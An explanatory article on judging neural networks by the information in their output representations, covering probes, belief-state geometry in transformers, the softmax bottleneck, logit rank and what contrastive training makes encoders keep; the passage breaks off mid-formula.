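# Top-down interpretability: judging neural networks by the information in their output representations

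## What is an output representation, and what does judging a network by it mean?

Top-down interpretability is an approach to explaining artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition, text search and chatbots. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and a short final calculation turns that list into an answer. Researchers who work top-down ask what information the list holds about the input and the world it came from. Those who work bottom-up instead study what the network's many small parts do and how they combine to produce the list.

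A neural network is made of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's answers score well. The activations of one layer form a vector, which is the layer's representation of the input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article in the journal *Distill*, describes this representation in image networks as a three-dimensional cube. These networks apply the same detectors at every position in the image, so two axes of the cube give the position and the third gives the detector.

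Most of these vectors are hidden representations, with more layers between them and the answer. The output representation is the last of them, the vector from which the network computes its answer in one simple step. That step is the readout, and it is usually linear. If h is the output representation, the score for the k-th possible answer is

s_k = w_k · h + b_k

where w_k is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b_k is a constant. The scores go by the name of logits. A standard formula, softmax, rescales them into probabilities.

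In an image classifier, the output representation is the penultimate layer. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, has 4,096 units in that layer, and its readout produces 1,000 scores, one per object class in the contest. In a text encoder, the output representation is the embedding, the vector that the encoder produces, and the simple last step is to compare embeddings. A search engine, for instance, ranks documents by the angle between their embeddings and the embedding of the query. In a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), the output representation is the final hidden state. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a final hidden state of 768 numbers, from which the readout computes 50,257 scores, one per token in the vocabulary. The model produces such a vector at every position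 in the text, and at later positions it also uses hidden representations from earlier ones. The final hidden state at one position therefore determines the prediction of the next token, but not everything the model will write after it.

The reason to single out this vector is that the answer depends on the input only through it. Two inputs with the same h get the same answer, however differently the earlier layers handled them, and information missing from h cannot affect the scores. But h can also contain information that plays no part in the answer. AlexNet's 1,000 weight vectors span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions of h, so there are at least 3,096 dimensions in which h can change without changing any score.

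### Measuring information

The usual measure comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. The entropy of a random quantity X, written H(X), is the average of −log₂ p(x) over its possible values x, where p(x) is the probability of x. It comes out in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between X and a representation R is the drop in uncertainty about X that comes from seeing R:

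I(X; R) = H(X) − H(X | R)

Here H(X | R) is the average entropy of X that remains for someone who knows R.

Suppose a toy network receives one of four pictures, each with probability 1/4, so the entropy of the input is 2 bits. An early layer has two units with activations a and b. The next layer computes u = max(0, a − b) and v = max(0, b − a), which are weighted sums with a cut-off, as described above.

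| Picture | Early layer (a, b) | Next layer (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| White cat | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Black dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| White dog | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The early layer gives each picture its own vector, so it carries all 2 bits. The next layer gives both cats the same vector, (0, 0). This vector occurs half the time and leaves one bit of uncertainty about which cat was shown. Every other vector identifies a single picture, so the average uncertainty is half a bit and the mutual information is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

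No choice of weights in the next layer could have raised the figure above 2. This follows from the data-processing inequality, I(X; R₂) ≤ I(X; R₁), which holds whenever R₂ depends on X only through R₁. Someone who has R₁ learns nothing more about X from R₂, so R₁ and R₂ together carry exactly as much information about X as R₁ alone. Together they also carry at least as much as R₂ alone, so R₂ cannot carry more than R₁. The inequality also holds if we replace the whole input X with a property of the world, such as the animal's species.

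The raw pixels of a photograph carry at least as much information about what the photograph shows as any layer of a network that processes it. If representations were judged only by how much information they carry, no layer would rank above the input. Later layers can, however, select which information to keep and change its format.

The toy network both drops the colour of the cats and makes the species easier to read. In the early layer, for any weighted sum of a and b, the two cats' values add up to the same total as the two dogs' values, so no threshold can put both cats on one side and both dogs on the other. In the next layer, u + v is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, so a linear readout can separate them.

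Researchers detect such differences with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a frozen representation. The usable information about the property is the information that a stated family of these simple predictors can extract. For example, when logistic regression, the standard linear probe, is trained to predict species from the early layer, it can do no better than assign even odds to every picture, so the usable information is 0 bits. On the next layer it is 1 bit, which is all the information there is about species. The usable information about species therefore rose even though the total information fell from 2 bits to 1.5.

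### Carried, usable, used

Whether the early layer represents species thus depends on what one means by "represents". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, identify three conceptions of representation used across their fields in *Use and usability*.

On the most permissive conception of representation, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This conception is common in machine learning, where it lets researchers call any hidden layer a representation of the input. But it gives no single answer to what a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects and bits of texture, so it represents all of them. The conception also leaves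 no room for mistakes. Baker and colleagues give the case of someone in prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual system carries as much information about the object as anyone else's, so the conception can't count it as misrepresenting where the object is.

Under a stricter conception, the information must be relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could use. The classic example is the retina. Its signals contain the identity of the object ahead, since everything a person learns about the object by sight passes through the retina, but that identity is not linearly readable there. Later stages of visual processing make it explicit, although by the data-processing inequality they cannot add information about the object. On the stricter conception, this change in format counts as a gain in what the brain represents.

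Baker and colleagues point out that a sufficiently elaborate decoder can recover object identity even from the retina, as the rest of the visual system does. They compare this case to an encrypted file, which can be read only with the key. "Usable" always means usable by some decoder, and the researcher's choice of decoder is an assumption. In brains, a linear decoder may be weaker than a real neuron, since single neurons can compute nonlinear functions. It may also be stronger, since a real neuron connects to few others and cannot take a weighted sum over the whole population. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in another format.

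The assumption is easier to defend for output representations than for brains or hidden layers, because the network's own next step is a linear map over the whole vector. A linear probe has the same form as that step but can have different weights, so it can use the dimensions of AlexNet's representation that the next step ignores.

This leads to the third conception, on which a state represents something only if the system uses it. When an animal judges which way a cloud of moving dots is drifting, many parts of its nervous system carry usable information about the direction of particular dots or clusters, but only some of them influence the judgment. Experimenters find out which ones do by interfering with them. Stimulating brain area MT changes a monkey's decisions about motion, which is a large part of the reason for saying that MT represents motion. The equivalent test for a neural network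 is to alter an internal state and see whether the output changes in the predicted way.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the three conceptions, since each suits different research questions. But researchers often take evidence for one as evidence for the next. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which conception they had in mind when thinking about representations, and which one they worked with in their papers. Some thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, or thought in terms of usability but published in terms of information. Nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it is consistent with the literature, where authors tend to care about a stronger claim than their methods can establish.

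### The units or the space?

So far we have treated the vector as one object. Many early researchers instead interpreted it one coordinate, or unit, at a time. They looked for the images that most activated a unit and took what those images had in common as the unit's meaning.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) is famous for introducing adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network misclassify them. It also includes a simple test of the usual method of studying a unit, which is to pick the images that maximise its activation. The activation of unit i is the product φ(x) · e_i, where φ(x) is the layer's vector for image x and e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The test is to replace e_i with a random direction v, a random mixture of all the units, and pick the images that maximise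 φ(x) · v.

They compared single units with random directions in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, using images it had not seen in training. The images that activated a single unit most strongly shared some feature, such as a round stroke at the bottom or a diagonal line. The images furthest along a random direction, which is a mixture of units, also shared a feature, such as a loop at the lower left. The same comparison on AlexNet, with photographs, produced groups of related images for both units and random directions. If random mixtures look as meaningful as single units, there is no particular reason to locate the meaning in the units. They concluded that the semantic information in the higher layers is in "the space, rather than the individual units".

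This evidence is thin. The images were judged by eye, on a few rows, without scoring or blinded raters. The method also considers only the images at the extreme end of each direction, and the paper concedes that this does not explain the network's behaviour elsewhere. If a network places similar images close together, the images at the far end of almost any direction will tend to look alike. The result is good evidence that the space has a meaningful layout, but much weaker evidence that the units lack meanings of their own.

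Szegedy and colleagues also make a shorter argument, which has held up better. They note that the word vectors of Tomas Mikolov and co-workers, in which directions correspond to relations between words, are stable only up to a rotation of the space. Rotating all the vectors together preserves every angle and distance but makes each coordinate a different mixture of the old ones. This is also true of any vector h that feeds a linear readout. Rotating h and each of the readout's weight vectors in the same way leaves every score unchanged. The mutual information is also unchanged, because a rotation can be undone, and a linear probe does exactly as well as before. So the amount of information in a representation, and how much of it a linear predictor can use, do not depend on the choice of axes.

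That argument does not make units meaningless either. Where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, as it does in most hidden layers and in AlexNet's penultimate layer, the axes are not interchangeable, and training may well favour them. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported this a year later. Paid online workers labelled what the images that excited a unit had in common. Early layers had more units that responded to colours and simple elements. Later layers had more that responded to objects and whole scenes, especially when the network was trained to recognise places.

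The dispute is now about which directions are the right ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats a network's representations as made up of features, each a direction that may or may not line up with a unit. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and a unit can respond to several unrelated features as a result. To find such directions, researchers train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In a pilot with vision models, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 randomly chosen neurons with 100 features from a sparse autoencoder. An automated evaluation found a consistent concept for only 28% of the neurons, and the features did substantially better. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora,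 Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in language models, the neurons of the feed-forward blocks give as sparse a set of features as the autoencoders do.

So the strong claim of 2013, that units are no better than random directions, looks wrong for at least some hidden layers. Top-down interpretability does not depend on that claim, because a vector can carry information that no single coordinate carries, whether or not some of its coordinates have clear meanings. In the toy network's early layer, for example, a is the colour of the animal, b gives information about the table's first column only in combination with a, and the two together carry the species.

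### Populations of neurons, and what "top-down" means

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brains. On the circuit view, which some call Sherringtonian after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, an explanation of thought names particular neurons and traces the connections between them. For the monkey watching the dots, it would follow the signal from motion-sensitive cells to the cells that add up the evidence, then to the eye movement the monkey uses to report its decision. On the population view, or Hopfieldian view, after John Hopfield's work on distributed networks, the joint activity of many neurons is a point in a space, and the decision is a path through that space. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) links the rise of this view to methods that record many neurons at once. It describes the path as confined to fewer dimensions than there are neurons, and each neuron's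 activity as one linear projection of the population's activity.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the contrast to artificial networks in *Representation Engineering* and gave "top-down" its best-known meaning. In their account, mechanistic interpretability, the main bottom-up programme, corresponds to the circuit view. Their own approach focuses on whole representations and abstracts away from the underlying mechanisms. It includes both reading concepts such as honesty from a model's internal states and altering those states to change its behaviour. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes it less sharply, counting population-level analysis as part of mechanistic interpretability, one of several scales of description that can coexist.

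"Top-down" also has meanings that have little to do with the size of the thing under study. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, call probing top-down because the researcher knows in advance what to look for. By that standard, searching one neuron for the concept "plural" would be top-down, but trying to reconstruct a sentence from its embedding with no concept in mind would not. *UniCog* (2026) applies the term to work that starts from a model's observable behaviour and looks for an explanation in its representations. *UniCog* includes saliency maps in this category, which mark the parts of an input that mattered most to an answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats top-down methods as a branch of mechanistic interpretability that starts by listing the algorithms a model might be running.

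Judging a network by its output representation is narrower than any of these. It means studying the vector from which the network produces its answer, by whatever method. A researcher might look for a chosen concept in that vector, try to reconstruct the input from it, or ask what a training method makes an encoder capture, as *Contextures* (2025) does.

Conclusions about what a network represents can depend on which layer we examine. Baker and colleagues mention an image network trained only to name an object's category. A linear probe can recover the object's pose from the network's middle layers, but not from its input or output layers. Someone who probed the middle layers would correctly report that they represent pose, but the output layers no longer do so in a linearly readable form.

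## What must a next-token predictor keep in its output representation?

The information a network must keep depends on its task. A network that only names an object's category, for example, can discard the object's pose. Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and part of what they must keep for that task follows from probability theory.

Let x_1, …, x_n be the tokens so far and h the output representation at position n. The network computes h from these tokens, and it computes the next token's probabilities from h alone. Suppose it is a perfect predictor, so that these probabilities are the true ones. Then h predicts the next token as well as the whole past does:

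p(x_{n+1} | x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_{n+1} | h)

A summary of the past with this property is called a predictive sufficient statistic. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) used the idea in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* to work out what the vector should contain for several kinds of data.

For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and ten tosses give seven heads. Any particular sequence with seven heads and three tails has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability density of θ is proportional to the same expression. The mean of this distribution, which is the probability of heads on the next toss, is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 8/12. A perfect predictor can therefore keep only the counts of heads and tails and discard their order.

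The output representation may omit even more. After a single toss that lands heads, the same formula gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3, which equals the earlier 8/12. A vector containing only this number would satisfy the equation above in both situations. But one more head would raise the probability to 9/13 in the first situation and to 3/4 in the second. Predicting the whole future therefore requires the counts, but the equation guarantees only that the vector contains enough to give the next toss's probabilities.

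### Three kinds of data

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of data for which a known summary is enough.

In exchangeable data, such as the coin tosses, the order of the tokens does not affect the probability of the sequence. One can treat the tokens as independent draws from a single distribution with unknown parameters. The posterior, which is the probability distribution over those parameters given the tokens so far, is then enough to predict the next token. A few numbers often determine the posterior. For draws from a bell curve, these are the number of draws, their mean and their variance.

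In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random from one step to the next, and each state has its own probabilities of producing each token. The past matters only through what it reveals about the state z:

p(x_{n+1} | past) = Σ_z p(x_{n+1} | z) p(z | past)

The list of probabilities p(z | past) is therefore enough. Researchers call this list a belief state, where "belief" just means a probability distribution. The formula also applies when the data come from one of finitely many possible sources, with sources in place of states.

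To test whether networks keep these summaries, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These were small, with three layers and vectors of 128 numbers. The researchers fitted linear probes to the vector at a sequence's last token and tested the probes on 1,000 new sequences.

The experiments on exchangeable data used sequences of 500 coin tosses or 500 draws from a normal or exponential distribution, with new parameters for each sequence. The probes recovered the sufficient statistics closely, even on a shifted distribution where the coins landed heads 80% of the time on average, compared with 20% in training.

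In the bell-curve experiment, probes recovered the spread as well as the mean. The theory requires only the mean, because predicting the mean was the best strategy under that network's training score. Transformers combine information across positions by taking weighted averages, so the architecture may easily produce such statistics whatever the objective, which is one reason probe results need controls.

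A vector of 128 numbers could also hold the first ten tokens themselves. To check this, Zhang and colleagues probed the vector at the tenth token of the bell-curve sequences for each of the ten values. The probe recovered the tenth token perfectly but not the other nine. Its estimates for those nine correlated with the true values, as expected, since every token is evidence about the distribution that produced it. The same vector gave the mean and standard deviation of all ten accurately, so the network had kept these summary statistics without most of the detail about individual values.

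The theory does not require the representation to contain the tenth token either. The token probably survives because a transformer starts from a vector for the current token at each position, and every layer adds its output to the running total, known as the residual stream. Sufficiency sets only a minimum for what the representation contains, so a trained network can carry more.

In hidden Markov data with four states and 64 tokens, probes recovered the belief about the next state with 90.8% accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues probed for the same belief in the vector one token later, accuracy fell to 66.6%, which suggests that the network largely overwrites old beliefs. Accuracy was only 53% to 60% in two of their other comparisons, but these are less informative because they tested for quantities that depend on the next token, which the network had not yet received.

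Four random distributions over 64 tokens are almost certain to be linearly independent, so the correct next-token probabilities already determine the belief. The 90.8% figure therefore does not show that the vector holds more than the next-token prediction.

For the finite list of sources, each sequence consisted of points drawn uniformly at random from one of 784 rectangles on a grid. The belief is a list of 784 probabilities, far longer than the network's vector, but it can be computed from just the number of points, n, and the outermost points in each direction. This is because a rectangle that contains all the points has probability proportional to 1/areaⁿ, and any other has probability zero. Probe accuracy was 87.3% after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. On an uneven grid, which made the task harder, it was 66% and 88.5%.

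### The geometry of belief states

A belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state. Every new token x moves the point according to Bayes' rule:

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and η′ is the new one. The entry of T^(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i produces x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For many processes, the reachable beliefs form a fractal.

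Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such a fractal inside a trained network. They used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. They recorded the final 64-number vector for every possible input and fitted a linear map from these vectors to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually over training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input and fitted the map again, all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

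In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities preserve the layout of the beliefs, so the result doesn't show whether the network keeps anything beyond those probabilities. Another process produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. For example, suppose an observer knows where the triples begin and has just seen a first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit still helps determine the third.

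Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs with a linear map from the final layer or any other single layer, but they could from all the layers together. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). So the network carried information about the more distant future, but its output representation did not hold that information in a linearly readable form. This does not make prediction worse, because at later positions a transformer can still use hidden representations from earlier positions.

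Shai and colleagues argue that a network needs this information somewhere. Two pasts can imply the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones, and a network that has merged them will get some of the later ones wrong. By a theorem, a recurrent network, which carries a single state from one step to the next, must keep everything relevant to the whole future in that state. For transformers, it is a hypothesis that the layers at each position together contain this information. The information doesn't have to be linearly readable. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the bit process perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs.

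Even where the final vector matches the beliefs, earlier vectors may not. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies one-layer transformers trained on Mess3-type processes. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention, the step that combines information across positions, adds up separate contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. The weights on these contributions shrink with distance. The resulting vectors form a fractal with a different shape from that of the beliefs. A small feed-forward network then turns this fractal into the correct one.

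Later work extended the theory beyond hidden Markov models. Some processes would need infinitely many hidden states, but a vector of three numbers, updated by the same formula, predicts them exactly. These numbers need not be probabilities. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, used linear maps from all the layers together to find such vectors in transformers and recurrent networks. The fit was poor in untrained networks. The word "quantum" refers to the mathematics, since a single quantum bit could generate one of the processes, but the networks ran on ordinary computers.

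To study how a network represents several hidden processes at once, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026) ran five three-state processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single tokens. A joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. Keeping the beliefs separate loses no information if each token updates the processes independently. In the trained network, 11 dimensions held 95% of the vectors' variance, and each process had its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others.

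The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the beliefs, because an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine. Keeping the beliefs separate now loses predictive information. The networks still reached about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and added more only later. When the noise was mild, their representations stayed close to the separate form throughout training. Real networks are not perfect predictors, and these erred systematically by treating linked beliefs as independent.

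### The softmax bottleneck

In some of these experiments, the output vector was much longer than the list of tokens. The transformer trained on Mess3 computed three scores from 64 numbers, so it had plenty of room for information that was not needed to compute them. In language models, the vector is shorter than the list of tokens. GPT-2, for example, computes 50,257 scores from 768 numbers.

Most language models leave out the constant b_k, so each score is just the inner product w_k · h. Put the scores for many contexts into a table S, with one row per context and one column per token. If H is the table of hidden states and W the table of weight vectors, then

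S = H Wᵀ

The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of S is at most the length of h, here 768, however many contexts and tokens there are. A 2017 paper by Yang and co-workers named this limit the softmax bottleneck. If the table of true log-probabilities has a rank much higher than 768, no setting of the hidden states can reproduce it exactly.

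The same algebra limits what else the final hidden state can hold. If the weight vectors w_k still span all 768 dimensions after their average is subtracted from each, as one would expect of 50,257 trained vectors, then the next-token probabilities determine h completely. AlexNet's penultimate layer has thousands of directions that don't affect its output, whereas the final hidden state of a language model like this has none. A perfect predictor of this kind would therefore have to give the same final hidden state to any two texts with the same true next-token probabilities. An actual model can give them slightly different states, but only if it also gives them slightly different probabilities. Any fact about the past that a probe finds in h must therefore also affect the model's next-token scores, though perhaps only slightly.

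### Low rank over longer futures

The bottleneck concerns one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, asked whether a model's predictions over longer stretches have a similarly simple structure. They defined an extended logit matrix. Each row stands for a history a, which is the beginning of a text. Each column stands for a future f together with a candidate token z. The entry is the score of z after the history and then the future, centred so that the scores of all tokens average zero:

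L(a; f, z) = log p(z | a, f) − average over z′ of log p(z′ | a, f)

If the matrix includes every possible future, a row contains everything the model would predict after that history. That matrix is far too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues sampled it. In their main experiments, they took up to 10,000 histories and as many futures from Wikipedia passages. Each history or future was a fragment of at most 200 characters. Histories and futures came from different passages, so most combinations were texts that nobody would write. For each future, they kept the 50 tokens most likely to follow it according to the model.

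They measured how well a low-rank matrix can approximate this one. Any matrix breaks down into a sum of rank-one pieces, whose sizes are its singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …. Keeping the r largest pieces gives the best rank-r approximation, and the squared error is the sum of σ_i² over the pieces left out. The singular values roughly followed a power law, σ_i ≈ C · i^(−α).

The sum of i^(−2α) stays finite only if α is greater than 1/2. In that case, a fixed rank can achieve a given relative error however large the matrix grows, whereas if α is below 1/2, the required rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. α was about 0.536 for the open language model OLMo-7b and slightly above 1/2 for most of the models and text sources tested. It was about 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1b.

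The structure therefore comes from training and appears early. Across checkpoints of OLMo-1b, the error of the low-rank approximation dropped sharply near the start of pretraining, then rose slowly towards its final value. Golowich and colleagues leave open why this happens.

The softmax bottleneck does not explain the result. Even if h were a single number, so that the one-token table had rank 1, that number could depend on the history and the future in any way. For example, it could be 1 when the future repeats the history exactly and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 histories and the same 10,000 strings as futures, its values would form a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank 10,000.

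An experiment with OLMo-1b supports the same conclusion. The researchers approximated the predictions for a new history by a weighted sum of the predictions for 40,000 other histories, then used that sum to write a continuation. When they chose the weights to match predictions across many futures, the continuations read well and used the new history. When they matched only the predictions for the next token, the text typically went off course after a few words.

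Golowich and colleagues prove that if the rank is exactly d, the model is equivalent to a much simpler one with a state of d numbers. Each token multiplies the state by a matrix, and a linear readout followed by softmax gives the next-token probabilities. The state is a sufficient statistic for all the model's later predictions. This result is about the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that the model stores this state in its final hidden state or in any other layer.

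Calling these ranks "low" is also generous. With an exponent α of 0.536, the relative error in a very large matrix shrinks only as r^(−0.036), so halving it requires multiplying the rank by more than 200 million. The researchers also note that α tends to fall slightly as they sample more histories and futures. Because α is only slightly above 1/2, the extrapolation to all possible texts is uncertain.

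Their follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), used texts that OLMo2-1b had generated and measured the average error per entry. That error fell roughly as r^(−0.1), so halving it still takes about a thousand times the rank. The paper proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn a low-rank model from its logits, but the proof requires the error to fall much faster than it did here.

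### From synthetic data to natural text

Nobody can write down the hidden states behind natural text, so nobody can compute the correct beliefs about them. A full belief about everything that shapes a text would need far more dimensions than any network's vectors have. A language model would have to compress it, for example by representing a separate belief about each factor.

In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, an expanded version of the work on sufficient statistics, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for a document's mixture of topics, which researchers can at least estimate. They report that large language models encode this mixture in both natural and synthetic texts. They estimated the mixtures with a standard topic model, which ignores word order and so treats the words as exchangeable. The result is encouraging, but topic is probably among the easiest things to infer from a text.

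Another approach is to give an artificial prompt to a language model trained on ordinary text. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) fed Llama-3.2-1B a long list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions settled close to the true distribution. Linear probes distinguished nine means at every layer, with accuracy rising from 87% at the first layer to 99% at the last.

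The vectors for different means lay along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues took last-layer vectors for a mean of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards those for 700. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted spread was much too wide. When they moved the vectors along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to the correct value. So a model trained on natural text can form the kind of summary that the theory describes, though the data here were still synthetic.

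Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer by hiding a known variable in prose. While the language model Gemma-2-2B generated text, Jerpelea pushed its hidden representations along one of eight directions found by a sparse autoencoder. The directions were arranged in a ring, and a Markov chain kept the current direction with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new 12-layer transformer on about 100 million tokens of this text and probed it for the correct belief about the current direction.

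At the best layer, the probe explained about half the variance in the belief (R² = 0.49). It identified the true direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. A control network trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising the current direction from its effect on the words, and only the remaining 0.08 can come from having learned how the directions follow one another. As the theory predicts, that advantage disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of direction.

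None of this shows that a language model tracks hidden variables in natural text, where nobody has planted them. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such variables in a hidden layer of Gemma-2-9B (layer 20) and found 13 groups of features whose activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four states would. A group could also have this shape if each feature responded to a different kind of context. Levinson therefore tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than the group's best single feature. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of the test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

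Levinson also altered the vector to see whether the text changed as expected. This test requires at least two corners of the shape to have recognisable meanings, and only one of the five groups met that condition. That group seemed to follow grammatical person, such as "I" versus "she". Its score for changing the text was 0.419, not far above the 0.358 of the best random group, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

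## What do labels, altered copies and captions teach a network to keep?

Next-token prediction pairs each stretch of text with the token that follows it. Other training methods use different pairs. An image classifier learns from photographs paired with labels. In self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, an encoder often learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image, such as two different crops. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions.

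Runtian Zhai and colleagues call the label, copy or caption a context variable. In *Contextures*, they prove that the statistical association between inputs and contexts determines what an ideal encoder keeps, and that this encoder is the ideal for many training methods.

### The expectation operator

Take any function g that gives each possible context a number. For example, g could be 1 for captions that contain the word "cat" and 0 for all others. The expectation operator T averages g over the contexts that go with an input x:

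(Tg)(x) = E[g(A) | x]

Here A is the context variable and E[… | x] means the average given x. In the example, (Tg)(x) is the probability that the caption of image x contains "cat".

Averaging flattens some functions more than others. If captions nearly always name the animal but mention the weather haphazardly, a function of the animal words keeps most of its variation, while a function of the weather words becomes almost constant. The singular functions of T rank the possibilities. They come in pairs, a function ν_i of the context and a function μ_i of the input, with

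Tν_i = s_i μ_i

Apart from the constant function, which a linear probe can add by itself, each μ_i and ν_i has mean 0 and variance 1. The μ_i are uncorrelated with one another, and so are the ν_i. The singular value s_i, which lies between 0 and 1, is the correlation between μ_i(X) and ν_i(A), so it measures how well the context A reveals the aspect of the input X that μ_i captures.

The central theorem is that, for many training objectives, an encoder with d coordinates reaches the minimum exactly when its coordinates span the same space as μ_1, …, μ_d, the functions with the d largest singular values. A linear probe can then read off any weighted sum of these functions. The theorem does not determine which coordinate holds which function, but this does not affect what the probe can read.

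Principal component analysis summarises a table by the few directions along which its rows vary most. With finitely many inputs and contexts, T is a table with a row for each input, a column for each context and the probability p(a | x) in each cell. The ideal encoder similarly keeps the d directions that account for most of the variation in this table.

### Four pictures and their captions

Suppose the inputs are the four equally likely pictures from the toy network, and each comes with a two-word caption. The species word is right 95% of the time and the colour word 70% of the time, independently. A black cat therefore gets the caption "black cat" with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The full table is:

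| Picture | "black cat" | "white cat" | "black dog" | "white dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 0.665 | 0.285 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| White cat | 0.285 | 0.665 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Black dog | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.665 | 0.285 |
| White dog | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.285 | 0.665 |

Let g be +1 for captions that say "cat" and −1 for captions that say "dog". The average of g over captions of the black cat is 0.665 + 0.285 − 0.035 − 0.015 = 0.9. The average is also 0.9 for the white cat, and it is −0.9 for both dogs. So T maps g to 0.9 times the function that is +1 for cat pictures and −1 for dog pictures, and 0.9 is the singular value. The same calculation for colour gives 0.4. The remaining function is +1 for black cats and white dogs and −1 for the other two pictures. Its singular value is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

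Training favours the largest value because it leaves the smallest error. Suppose an encoder φ for pictures and an encoder ψ for captions each have one coordinate. Training minimises the average of (φ(X) − ψ(A))² while holding the variance of φ at 1, since otherwise both encoders could output zero for everything. For a given φ, the best ψ is the average of φ(X) over the pictures that go with the caption. If φ is the singular function μ_i, the remaining error is 1 − s_i², which is 0.19 for species, 0.84 for colour and 0.87 for their combination. A mixture of the three has an error between 0.19 and 0.87.

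The one-dimensional encoder therefore gives both cats one value and both dogs another. It drops colour, even though the captions carry some information about it. A second coordinate would add colour, and the two coordinates together would identify the picture. But a linear probe would need a third coordinate to separate the black cat and white dog from the white cat and black dog.

If the context is only the species label, species has the value 1 and colour has the value 0. The encoder then gains nothing from keeping colour, however many coordinates it has. The same is true if the context is an altered copy that shows the same animal in a random colour.

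Zhai and colleagues also prove that the ideal encoder is the best one for a certain class of tasks. They define a task's compatibility with a context as

ρ = √(Σ s_i² u_i² / Σ u_i²)

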